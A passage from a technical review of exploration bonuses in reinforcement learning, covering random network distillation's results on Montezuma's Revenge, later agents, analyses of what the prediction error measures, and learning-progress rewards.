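The agent did better with more parallel games. Burda and colleagues trained it on 32, 128 and 1,024 copies of the game for similar numbers of updates, or 0.5, 2 and 16 billion frames. The largest runs, which used a policy with memory, averaged 10,070 points at the end, and OpenAI reports that each found 20 to 22 rooms. As with the Super Mario agents, the larger runs also received much more experience.

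The best-known result came from the agent with a memory and the fewest parallel copies of the game, 32. Burda and colleagues trained it for longer, up to 1.6 billion frames, and its average score reached 7,570. One of the ten runs visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, with a score of 17,500. That score came from a single episode, so it doesn't show how well the agent usually played.

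In a footnote, Burda and colleagues report a large discrepancy between two sets of runs that used the same setting but different seeds. They compared discount factors for a policy without memory using five seeds, then ran the best setting again with ten different seeds for the scaling experiment. They give two possible reasons for the discrepancy. A few discrete choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or to the right, may dominate a run's final score and produce many outliers. The first set of runs also used an earlier version of the code. They recommend that later work compare against the second set, which they reproduced with the published code.

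The first explanation alone could produce big differences. Suppose half of all runs ended with a score of 2,500 and half with 10,000. The average of five runs would then have a standard deviation of about 1,700, and the average of ten runs about 1,200. Two such averages would often differ by 2,000 points even if nothing had changed. RND's lead over the forward-model bonus is still very likely real, but smaller differences between settings are hard to trust.

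According to OpenAI's post, small programming details could also make the difference between an agent that never leaves the first room and one that can complete the level. One bug set an array to zero, so the extrinsic return continued past the end of the game. The researchers noticed it only because the extrinsic value estimates rose and fell in a suspiciously regular pattern.

### Playing with skulls and wasting keys

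Once the agent had collected every extrinsic reward it could get reliably, it often began to interact with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to survive, which keeps the predictor's error high. RND therefore rewards the agent for seeing these rare screens again, even though this does not help it find another room.

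A second limitation concerns planning. The first level has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys for them by walking past earlier doors, even though opening those would earn an immediate reward.

RND gives the agent too little incentive to save keys. The intrinsic reward for carrying them would have to make up for the extrinsic reward the agent loses by not opening earlier doors, and the benefit of saving them comes only much later. Burda and colleagues observed that the agent rarely arrived with two keys, and then only by accident. They conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as learning what happens when the agent touches an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long time.

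### Montezuma's Revenge after 2018

The next agents kept RND as one part of a larger system. *Never Give Up* addressed the problem that a bonus disappears once a place is familiar, even if the agent still has to pass through it to reach something new. Its agent extracts features from each observation with an inverse model like ICM's and stores them in a memory. The more similar observations the memory already holds, the smaller the reward. The memory is cleared at the start of each episode, so familiar rooms become rewarding again. The reward is then multiplied by a factor between 1 and 5, based on RND's error, which is higher for observations that are unusual across the whole of training.

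Badia and colleagues trained this agent for 35 billion frames, with three seeds. It learned 32 policies at once, ranging from one trained only on the game's score to one trained with considerable weight on exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged about 10,400, but so did a simpler agent that combined the same base algorithm with RND alone. In Pitfall, the new agent averaged 8,400 and the simpler one scored nothing. The new agent was the first to get a positive score in Pitfall without demonstrations or hand-designed features.

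In a version of the agent with a single policy, removing RND lowered the average score in Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised it in Pitfall from 9,400 to 15,200. Badia and colleagues suggest three reasons for the rise in Pitfall: many rooms look alike, so RND gives little reward for reaching a new one; the on-screen timer makes old rooms look new; and RND draws the agent toward danger, which is harmful in a game with so many hazards. They did not test these reasons separately, and scores in Pitfall varied widely between runs.

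*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to exceed the human benchmark in all 57 standard Atari games. The agent still used RND in the same role, but a bandit algorithm now chose which of the 32 policies to follow, and separate networks estimated the extrinsic and intrinsic returns. Going back to a shared network lowered the average human-normalised score on ten difficult games by more than 20%. By contrast, two value heads did not help RND, but those heads shared most of one network, and the learning algorithm was different. Agent57 averaged 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge, so its greater generality brought no progress on that game.

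A successor called MEME needed much less experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced MEME, reports a score of 12,437 after one billion frames, when Agent57 had reached 200. The paper also reports a score of 9,429 for MEME with sticky actions.

Programs that can save the state of the game and return to it scored much higher. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, restores one of them and explores from there. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, explain that Go-Explore groups similar screens by hand-designed rules and explores a version of the game without randomness. It then trains a policy to reproduce the successful routes under normal conditions. Go-Explore's average score was 43,791.

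Mhammedi and Cohan's method, Go-With-Uncertainty, uses RND's error to guide a search, not to reward a policy. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for 5 to 15 steps. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring survivor in its group, breaking ties by largest RND error. After 400 million frames, the search had found routes worth an average of 98,249 points over 100 seeds. When the program chose among the survivors at random, it did not complete the first level.

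In a second phase, the policy practises the ends of these routes first and then starts from earlier and earlier points. The finished policies averaged 196,312 points, with averages for individual runs ranging from 130,501 to 263,111. So the RND error can guide exploration far beyond the first level. The result also suggests that a main weakness of the 2018 agent was how slowly a policy trains on a changing bonus. But Go-With-Uncertainty has other advantages, since it can restore saved games, gives the score priority over novelty and receives a signal when the player loses a life.

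Some of its best policies also avoid the difficulty with the keys. The key in the first room reappears after a while, and these policies wait nearby to collect it again instead of travelling to distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan regard this as a legitimate feature of the game, but they blocked a separate bug that let the agent exchange keys for points indefinitely.

In other recent work, Hou and colleagues report that an agent rewarded for learning progress began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Plain PPO can eventually reach a score of about 2,500, so scoring early is weak evidence of how high an agent's score will get.

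In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer on a single copy of the game for 200 million frames, a tenth of RND's usual budget. Wayfarer learns skills that last several steps, such as moving right and down a ladder, and chooses among these skills and single actions. It averaged 4,187 points, compared with 1,829 for DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns a model of the game, and 40 for Rainbow, an older agent without such skills.

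The table shows average scores, with MEME's taken from the runs with sticky actions.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Frames | Restores saved games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 2 billion | no |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 10,400 | 8,400 | 35 billion | no |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | 18,756 | up to 90 billion | no |
| Go-Explore (2021) | 43,791 | about 6,950 | 10 billion | yes |
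| MEME (2022) | 9,429 | 7,821 | 1 billion | no |
| Go-With-Uncertainty (2026) | 196,312 | 101,972 | about 20 billion | yes |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 4,187 | −3 | 0.2 billion | no |

According to Badia and colleagues, an agent must enter the second level of Montezuma's Revenge to score more than about 16,000. No agent in the table that plays without restoring saved games averages that much. The first level was still a serious obstacle for these agents years after RND, although programs that can restore saved games now get far beyond it.

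## What the random-network error measures

RND's error is usually high on unfamiliar screens, but this doesn't show how fast the error falls with repeated visits, or whether it measures epistemic uncertainty. Later work suggests that the error is only loosely related to visit counts. It matches a standard measure of uncertainty under idealised conditions, which RND agents don't meet.

### How fast the error falls

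In the simplest case, the target and the predictor each output one number, a weighted sum of the features of an observation x. Call the difference between the two outputs the gap. One step of gradient descent on x, with half the squared gap as the loss, changes the gap at x and at any other observation y:

new gap at x = (1 − α‖x‖²) × old gap at x

new gap at y = old gap at y − α(x · y) × old gap at x

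Here α is the learning rate, and the dot product x · y is large if the two observations have similar features. If x has length 1 and α is 0.1, each visit shrinks the gap by a tenth, and the squared error after n visits is 0.81ⁿ times its initial value.

| Visits | Squared error, α = 0.1 | Squared error, α = 0.05 | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.0002 | 0.017 | 0.16 |

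A count-based bonus of 1/√n is twice as large after 10 visits as after 40, while the squared error with a learning rate of α = 0.1 is more than 500 times as large. Halving the learning rate happens to bring the error close to 1/√n at 10 visits, but at 40 visits the error is still far below 1/√n. Training the predictor on only some of the screens, as Burda and colleagues did, also slows the decline.

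If y is orthogonal to x (x · y = 0), seeing x never reduces the error at y, so a state orthogonal to everything the agent has seen still earns the full reward. But if y has length 1 and x · y = 0.8, fully learning x removes 64% of the expected error at y before the agent first visits y. This reduction is useful if the two screens differ only by a shadow, but harmful if they differ by something important, such as a key.

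### Error against true visit counts

Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared RND's error with true visit counts. Their agent moved through a 42 by 42 grid, which it saw as an 84 by 84 pixel image. After 100,000 steps, they plotted three bonuses against 1/√n, the true bonus for a state visited n times. RND's error roughly followed the true bonus, with a lot of scatter, and fell faster than 1/√n for frequently visited states, as in the linear example. A pseudo-count from PixelCNN, a density model for images, was worse because it gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times.

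Their own method, the Coin Flip Network, was the most accurate. At every visit, the program flips a set of coins, records each result as 1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the image. Because the flips are random, the network can do no better than output the average of all the results for that state. After one visit, the average for a coin is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After three visits, the flips all agree a quarter of the time, which gives a square of 1, and otherwise the square is 1/9. The expected square is therefore

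1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3

After n visits it is 1/n, so the square root of the average over many coins estimates the count-based bonus.

This works only if old flips count as much as new ones. A network that moved a tenth of the way towards each new result would mostly reflect recent flips. Its output would eventually vary as much as an average of 19 flips, so the estimated count would level off at about 19. Lobel and colleagues avoid this by storing past states with their flips and training on them repeatedly, which takes extra memory.

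More accurate counts did not always produce a better agent. The Coin Flip Network and RND performed similarly in the deterministic grid and in Montezuma's Revenge with the usual sticky actions. When Lobel and colleagues made either environment more random, the Coin Flip Network did better. This makes sense because a 1/√n bonus allows for the repeated visits an agent needs to average out randomness. In a deterministic environment, one visit can be enough to learn what an action does, so a bonus that falls too fast does less harm.

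### Unequal rewards for equally familiar states

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) examines inconsistencies in RND's rewards. Before training, every state is equally new, but the two random networks' outputs happen to differ more for some states than for others. After long training, the remaining errors do not separate frequently visited states from rarely visited ones well enough.

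Distributional RND uses several fixed random target networks. At each visit to a state, it trains the predictor to match one of them, chosen at random. The predictor's best output is the average of the outputs it has been trained to match, which approaches the mean of all the targets as visits accumulate. The bonus combines the squared distance between the predictor's output and that mean with an estimate of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits.

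Yang and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each method's bonuses were from the ideal. They averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen datasets.

| Comparison | RND | Distributional RND |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, against equal bonuses | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| After training, against 1/√n | 0.095 | 0.048 |

Their theoretical explanation for the more even start is less convincing. For linear networks whose weights have variance σ², they show that the expected initial bonus with N targets is

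(1 + 1/N) × σ²‖x‖²

Going from one target to ten lowers the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.1, which shrinks the difference between any two states' bonuses. But it lowers every bonus in the same proportion, so each state's share of the total stays the same. The KL divergence depends only on these shares, so the measured improvement must have another cause.

In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) replaced the set of targets with a normal distribution. A fixed random network supplies its mean for each state, and every visit draws a new value for the predictor to learn. They also estimate 1/n with a formula that is less noisy than the one in distributional RND. Suppose a target's output is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that its mean and variance are both 1, and the agent has visited once:

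- **Distributional RND:** (output² − mean²) / variance gives −1 or 3
- **Random distribution distillation:** (output − mean)² / variance gives 1 in both cases

Both formulas average to 1, the correct value of 1/n. But distributional RND then takes the square root of its estimate, and an estimate of −1 has no real square root. Averaging over many outputs makes negative estimates rarer.

Fang and colleagues tested how the bonuses fall by giving five observations the same number of visits, n. RND's rewards differed markedly among the five, while Fang and colleagues' new estimate stayed closer to 1/n. However, the bonus their method gives the agent also falls roughly as 1/n, faster than the usual count-based bonus.

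Their agent averaged about 8,240 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 6,830 for distributional RND and 5,490 for RND. In Gravitar, their agent averaged 3,340 points and distributional RND 3,880. Each average comes from five runs, but the published standard errors measure variation across test episodes, and several are exactly zero, so they give little idea of how much the runs differed.

### When the reward disappears

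A predictor can also learn to copy the target so well that its error is close to zero even on new screens. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, tested for this using 2,700 states from an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge. They trained the predictor only on past states and measured its error on later ones, including the next 128 steps. RND's error fell towards zero as training went on.

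Pecháč and colleagues blame the random target. Its features differ clearly between rooms but vary little within a room, so those for a new screen in a familiar room are easy to copy. They therefore train the target too. In one of three versions, it learns to give two noisy copies of the same screen the same features, and to place the features of different screens a distance of 1 apart. With all three versions, the error stayed much higher on unseen states and did not converge to zero.

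They then trained agents in ten environments, with up to nine runs for each. The table shows the average reward per episode in eight of them. In the Atari games, every increase in the score counts as 1. Coinrun and Caveflyer are from Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated games, and were played on levels known to be hard to explore.

| Environment | PPO alone | RND | Trained target (range of three versions) |
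|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 5.3 | 7.8–8.9 |
| Gravitar | 1.2 | 6.6 | 4.7–10.1 |
| Venture | 0 | 11.2 | 9.5–11.4 |
| Private Eye | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.8–6.4 |
| Solaris | 8.1 | 3.8 | 4.0–11.6 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coinrun | 0 | 0.3 | 2.6–9.4 |
| Caveflyer | 0 | 0 | 7.3–11.1 |

The advantage was large in Coinrun and Caveflyer, but no version was best in every game, and two of the three did worse than RND in Gravitar. A trained target also lacks the stability of a fixed one, and it does not solve the noise problem. In Pitfall, blinking and moving creatures kept producing screens that were hard to copy, and Pecháč and colleagues think this misled their agents.

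### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

Burda and colleagues also connected RND's error with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution over functions and uses data to narrow it down to a posterior. Uncertainty is high wherever the remaining functions' outputs differ. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) approximates the posterior with an ensemble of separately trained networks. Each member is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one, and training makes the sum fit the data. Away from the data, the trainable network has not learned to cancel the random one, so the members' outputs differ.

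Now suppose that the correct answer is zero for every example. On the data, training then aims for

trainable network + random network = 0

The trainable network has to copy the random one with the sign reversed, which is essentially RND's task. Burda and colleagues therefore interpret each output of the RND networks as one member of an ensemble, and the average squared error as an estimate of the ensemble's variance.

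In Bayesian linear regression with a known noise level, the variance depends on which inputs are in the data and not on the correct answers. Uncertainty about a function that is always zero is therefore the same as uncertainty about a function worth learning, provided the inputs and the type of model are the same. RND usually takes only the observation as input, so its error can't reflect uncertainty about an untried action in a familiar room.

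Burda and colleagues relied on an analogy with linear regression. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved a version for neural networks under these assumptions:

- The networks are fully connected and infinitely wide.
- The predictor, the target and the ensemble members have the same architecture and independent random initial weights.
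- Training uses infinitely small steps and continues until the networks fit a fixed dataset.

In this limit, the gap changes much as it did in the linear example. The neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes the output for another, replaces the dot product. The expected squared error is twice the variance of the ensemble, because the predictor and the target both contribute randomness. For K outputs, half the average squared error has the same distribution as the variance measured in an ensemble of K + 1 networks.

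Chance alone therefore causes little scatter in the error when the networks have many outputs. With 512 outputs, the standard deviation of the error is √(2/512), or about 6%, of its mean. If equally familiar states get very different rewards, the more likely cause is that some resemble the rest of the data more than others do, or that the networks are too narrow for the infinite-width approximation to be accurate.

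The result applies to ensembles trained in the ordinary way, whose variance does not always match that of a Bayesian posterior. Zanger and colleagues also construct a target for which the distribution of errors exactly matches the Bayesian one in the same limit.

The theorem also implies that a fully trained RND predictor copies the target exactly on every input in the data, so its error is zero whether the agent has visited a state once or a thousand times. Zero is correct as a measure of uncertainty, since the target has no noise and one example reveals its output. The gradual decline that makes RND's error resemble a visit count comes from incomplete training, which the theorem excludes. Real RND agents also depart from the theorem's assumptions by using networks of limited width and training them on data that changes with the policy.

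### Detecting unfamiliar actions and answers

The same error can serve as a penalty. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try out actions, so it may overestimate the value of actions that the data doesn't cover. Researchers can discourage such actions by subtracting a novelty bonus from their estimated value, which is called anti-exploration. When RND supplies this bonus, it takes both the state and the action as input.

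*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reports that Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded in 2022 that RND did not separate familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough for this purpose. Rezaeifar's group suspected that RND worked without changes only for images and discrete actions. Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on data from a simulated walking robot, with the state and action joined into one vector. They compared recorded actions with random ones and with recorded actions plus noise. RND's error distinguished the unfamiliar actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 networks did.

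The only difference Nikulin and colleagues found in the published code was that Rezaeifar and colleagues had used a predictor two layers smaller than the target. Such a predictor may be unable to copy the target even on familiar data, but this explanation remains uncertain because the settings behind the earlier publication were not available. Conversely, with state variables as input, Nikulin and colleagues sometimes saw a predictor larger than the target copy it even on unfamiliar inputs. Burda and colleagues had not seen this with handwritten digits.

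RND detected unfamiliar actions, but an agent that used its error as a penalty performed poorly. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues trained policies mainly to minimise the penalty, without any task reward. This should have taught the policies to imitate the recorded actions, but with most ways of combining state and action in the target network it did not, and sometimes the policies moved further away from those actions.

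The exception was feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). A FiLM target processes the action and uses the state to scale and shift the values h in a hidden layer:

output = γ(state) × h + β(state)

In a small example with two-dimensional actions, following the penalty's slope under FiLM led smoothly to the recorded actions from any starting point. When the target received state and action as one joined vector, the slope was erratic except near those actions. This matters because this algorithm's policy learns by following that slope. PPO treats RND's reward as a given number, so an erratic slope does not affect it in the same way.

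With FiLM, the method averaged 85.2 on 18 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, while the best method without ensembles that had results on all 18 averaged 73.6. On six maze datasets it averaged 76.6, against 63.0 for the best such method. The maze result may be less robust, because Yang and colleagues list an average of 60.9 for the same method, a figure they took from a later paper. They report 76.0 for distributional RND.

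*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied a similar penalty to language models. The system generates many answers to a question and picks the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. With 512 answers per question, this often selects unusual answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty is the error of a predictor trained to copy the reward model's internal features. Subtracting it from the score raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. When the predictor copied a random network instead, accuracy reached at most 74.9%.

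## Learning progress computed with neural networks

A reward for learning progress is meant to measure whether the agent can learn anything from an observation, whereas RND's error measures how unfamiliar the observation is. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity computed learning progress by keeping a list of errors for each region of a small space, which is impractical for images. With deep networks, researchers have instead compared the current model with an earlier version of itself or looked at how the model's weights change.

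### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a forward model that gives a probability to every possible next observation. They compared it with a copy saved k updates earlier:

intrinsic reward = log p_new(next observation) − log p_old(next observation)

If the old model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.1 and the new one gives it 0.2, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Once the model stops changing, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero, however random the next observation is.

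Achiam and Sastry also tested a reward of −log p_new, called surprisal, which is a form of prediction error. It worked more consistently than learning progress. With k = 1, progress succeeded in two of the four simulated control tasks they tried it on. In MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, the model converged so early that the reward was exactly zero. Increasing k to 10 made the results much worse in control tasks but hardly affected those in Atari games, and they could not explain why. In Freeway, 6 of 10 runs found a reward without any bonus, 8 with progress and all 10 with surprisal. Progress did better in Bank Heist, where agents reached high scores almost 20% sooner with it than with no bonus, compared with 10% sooner with surprisal.

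The control tasks were deterministic, so they gave learning progress no opportunity to show its main advantage over prediction error.

A copy that is only one update old may be almost identical to the current model. But to compare with the model from 1,000 updates ago at every step, the program has to store all the versions in between. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, found more than three versions impractical. They replaced the stored versions with one slowly updated average:

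old weights ← 0.9995 × old weights + 0.0005 × new weights

About half of this average comes from the last 1,400 updates. The reward is the averaged model's loss minus the current model's loss.

In their test, a simulated robot stood in the middle of a room and could only turn to look at one of four areas. In the noisiest version, objects moved at random in three areas, while the fourth contained a more predictable activity, such as one ball chasing another. Kim and colleagues scored each method by the inverse of its model's final loss and divided by the score of a robot that turned at random:

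| Intrinsic reward | Score relative to random turning |
|---|---|
| Progress against the slow average | 13.8 |
| Progress against the previous update | 2.5 |
| RND | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.76 |
| Prediction error | 0.59 |

RND often favoured the random objects because they appeared in the widest variety of positions. The three models in the disagreement method did not converge on a common prediction for these objects, so their disagreement stayed high.

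The advantage is large, but the setting was favourable. The model received the positions of objects instead of images, and Kim and colleagues specified which objects interact. Every area was one or two turns away, so the robot did not have to plan a route. The learning curves also show only the best five of ten seeds for each method.

### Rewarding changes in the weights

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 intrinsic rewards in an even simpler setting with a single state. Each action gave the agent a sample of one quantity whose mean it had to estimate. Some quantities were constant, some drifted, and some were pure noise around a fixed mean. One of the most reliable rewards was simply the change in the estimate:

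intrinsic reward = |new estimate − old estimate| = step size × |error|

Learning progress is related to information gain, the amount by which data change a learner's beliefs. If the belief is a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ², the information gain from one sample is (new estimate − old estimate)² / (2σ²).

But the reward works only if the learner stops reacting to noise. With a fixed step size of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 keeps changing the estimate by about 0.08 per sample, and the agent is rewarded for that change forever. Linke and colleagues therefore recommend learners that adjust their own step size. Their learners raised the step size when successive errors had the same sign and lowered it when the sign kept changing. At a step size of 0.001, the same noise gives a reward of only 0.0008.

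### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method of Hou and colleagues, uses a second network in place of an old copy. The first network is a forward model. The second, the error model, predicts how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. At each step:

1. The agent acts, and the program computes the logarithm of the forward model's mean squared error.
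2. It stores this value with the observation and action in a short queue, which held 100 errors in the maze experiment described below.
3. The agent receives the error model's prediction minus the actual value.

Both networks train at regular intervals. The errors in the queue come from the forward model before the update, so training on them teaches the error model what to expect from the previous version. The reward is therefore

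intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Because of the logarithms, the reward depends on the ratio of the two errors. Halving the error gives a reward of 0.69, whether it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.004 to 0.002. For static whose squared error stays at 0.25 per pixel, the expected and actual errors are equal, so the reward is zero.

Schmidhuber's 1991 reward was the change in a predicted error after one update, while LPM compares the predicted error with an error the agent has just observed. The current forward model has not yet trained on that observation, so memorising it cannot by itself produce a reward.

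However, a new place can initially produce a negative reward. Suppose the forward model's error is 0.01 in familiar rooms, and the error model predicts the same for a new room where the actual error is 0.10. The reward is log(0.01/0.10), or −2.3. If the error model then learns to predict 0.10 and the forward model's error falls to 0.05, the reward becomes 0.69. Whether the agent returns often enough to collect these positive rewards depends on how well the error model generalises and how much the policy explores at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues saw the intrinsic reward rise sharply when the agent reached a new area, so the positive rewards evidently outweighed the negative ones there.

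### What the theorem about information gain assumes

Hou and colleagues prove a relationship between an idealised version of this reward and information gain. They consider a prior distribution over models and the posterior distribution after seeing some data, and make two main assumptions:

- The probability of the data under a model depends only on the model's mean squared error: log probability = −c × log(error) + constant, where c is positive.
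- The current model fits the data at least as well as models from the posterior do on average, measured by log probability.

The idealised reward is the average log error of models from the prior minus the log error of the current model. Under these assumptions,

intrinsic reward ≥ information gain / c

If the information gain is zero, so is the reward. The converse also holds if models with different errors give the data different probabilities.

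The inequality does not establish that a larger reward means more information, although Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. With c = 1, one observation could have a reward of 3 and an information gain of 0.5, while another has a reward of 2 and an information gain of 2. The idealised reward also averages over many possible models and can never be negative. The agent's actual reward uses an average learned from the errors of earlier versions and can be negative, as in the new room. The theorem is a reason to think the approach is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that this agent seeks out the most informative observations.

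A second theorem concerns the simpler comparison between the current model and a single old one. That old model may happen to do unusually well on a particular observation. Suppose three earlier versions would have had errors of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60, and the current error is 0.20. Compared with the first version alone, the reward is log(0.15/0.20), or −0.29, as if the agent had forgotten something. Averaging the three log errors is equivalent to using an error of 0.30, which gives a reward of log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41.

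The proof depends on an old model that fits the data better than the current one. No such model exists if the current model is the best possible fit, as Hou and colleagues recommend. Their conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because an old model that fits equally well would give a reward of zero even when the data were informative.

A stored copy also has an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover. The program tests the stored copy and the current model on the same observation, so random variation in that observation largely cancels. Suppose a screen shows one of two pictures at random, and the model has stopped learning, with an error of 0.1 for one picture and 0.4 for the other. A stored copy makes the same errors as the current model, so the reward is always zero. The error model can only predict the average log error, which corresponds to an error of 0.2, so LPM's reward switches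 randomly between 0.69 and −0.69. This reward averages zero, but the policy has to learn from a noisier signal. Hou and colleagues compare LPM with six other methods, none of which rewards learning progress, so their experiments don't show whether an error model works better than a slowly updated copy.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

One of those six methods keeps prediction error as the reward and subtracts the part due to noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a forward model to output two numbers for every pixel: a predicted value and a variance, which estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. Averaged over all pixels,

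intrinsic reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

With η = 1, static with a squared error of 0.25 and a predicted variance of 0.25 gives no reward. Aleatoric mapping agents (AMA) and LPM both estimate how large an error to expect. AMA subtracts this estimate from the actual error, so it rewards observations that are harder to predict than expected, while LPM subtracts in the other direction and rewards observations that have become easier to predict.

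Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested AMA on pixels in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, with an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. AMA scored higher than plain pixel prediction, RND and curiosity with inverse features when this action was available, but did worse than RND and inverse features without it. The researchers set η to 2 in these games, so noise that the model has fully learned gives a negative reward. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid noise, which could be a disadvantage when the only route to a goal leads through something unpredictable.

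They also found a trap in Bank Heist that no experimenter had added. In this game, the player drives through a maze to rob banks, which move to random positions whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent with inverse features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions were hard to predict. The agent covered less of the maze, but its score rose because a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car. Adding the variance correction increased the agent's coverage and lowered its score. Burda and colleagues had not seen randomness trap an agent in Atari games, perhaps partly because the score can rise even when the agent is trapped.

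AMA's main weakness is that its variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar observations, which are the ones an exploring agent needs to judge. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method is not guaranteed to subtract only noise.

### Results with and without added noise

Hou and colleagues first used MNIST digits to test how quickly the rewards respond to noise, without an agent choosing actions. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both cases reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps and differed between the two cases until then. A third method, episodic novelty through temporal distance (EDT), rewards observations that seem many steps away from everything else in the current episode. It kept giving the random digits the higher reward.

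Next came a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states, which the agents saw as colour images of 160 by 120 pixels. They received no extrinsic reward, and Hou and colleagues counted the states each one visited, averaged over ten seeds:

- **No noise:** EDT visited the most states, 1,276. LPM's overall average implies about 1,269.
- **A wall of random pixels in the middle room:** LPM visited the most, 1,434.
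- **A random photograph whenever the agent chose to do nothing:** LPM visited the most, 1,340.

The difference between EDT and LPM in the noise-free maze is negligible. Averaged over the three conditions, LPM visited 1,348 states, 7.6% more than the second-best method. Oddly, LPM visited 165 more states with the noisy wall than without noise. Random variation between runs may explain some of this difference, in which case the 7.6% lead is not very secure.

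The differences were larger in a version of MountainCar with continuous actions, where the agent observes only the car's position and velocity. Hou and colleagues removed the usual rewards and placed three new ones at random. For the noisy version, they added a second action dimension. When its value was above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers instead of its observation. They divided the possible positions and velocities into 100 bins and measured the share that the agent visited, using five random seeds.

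| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-feature curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |

EME rewards large changes between successive observations, measured by a learned distance. Four methods covered more than LPM without noise, but all four covered less than LPM with noise. The drop for inverse-feature curiosity is far too large to be chance and is consistent with Burda and colleagues' television experiment. LPM's lead over disagreement is much less certain. If the published margins are standard deviations across seeds, the lead of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points.

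The noisy version also makes exploration harder for agents that are not attracted to noise. A policy that chooses the second action dimension at random around zero freezes the car half the time. Some of the lost coverage therefore comes from wasted steps, and an agent that learns to keep that dimension below zero, for any reason, does well.

For the Atari tests, Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each game. In the noisy versions, these actions triggered random photographs. LPM had the highest average score in four of the six combinations of game and noise condition. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME was the best method in Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with noise. Points are frequent in all three games, so these scores measure resistance to distraction more than the ability to find sparse rewards.

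Hou and colleagues also tested LPM in a small grid where the agent has to get past lava, and LPM did about as well as ICM. In Montezuma's Revenge, the test with the sparsest rewards, LPM began to score earlier than RND. Their reimplementation of Never Give Up had not scored after 50 million steps, but that is a tiny fraction of the steps used to train the original agent.

The experimenters added the noise themselves in every test that had it. In all the tests with agents except the one with the noisy wall, a useless action triggered the noise. An agent could avoid the noise without giving up anything it needed. The results are good evidence that LPM resists this kind of distraction, but they don't show how well it handles randomness that is part of the task, such as the banks in Bank Heist.

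### Gradient-Momentum Coupling

A model may also be learning while its error stays the same. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) therefore measures progress from changes in the weights, as Linke and colleagues did, but also takes the direction of those changes into account.

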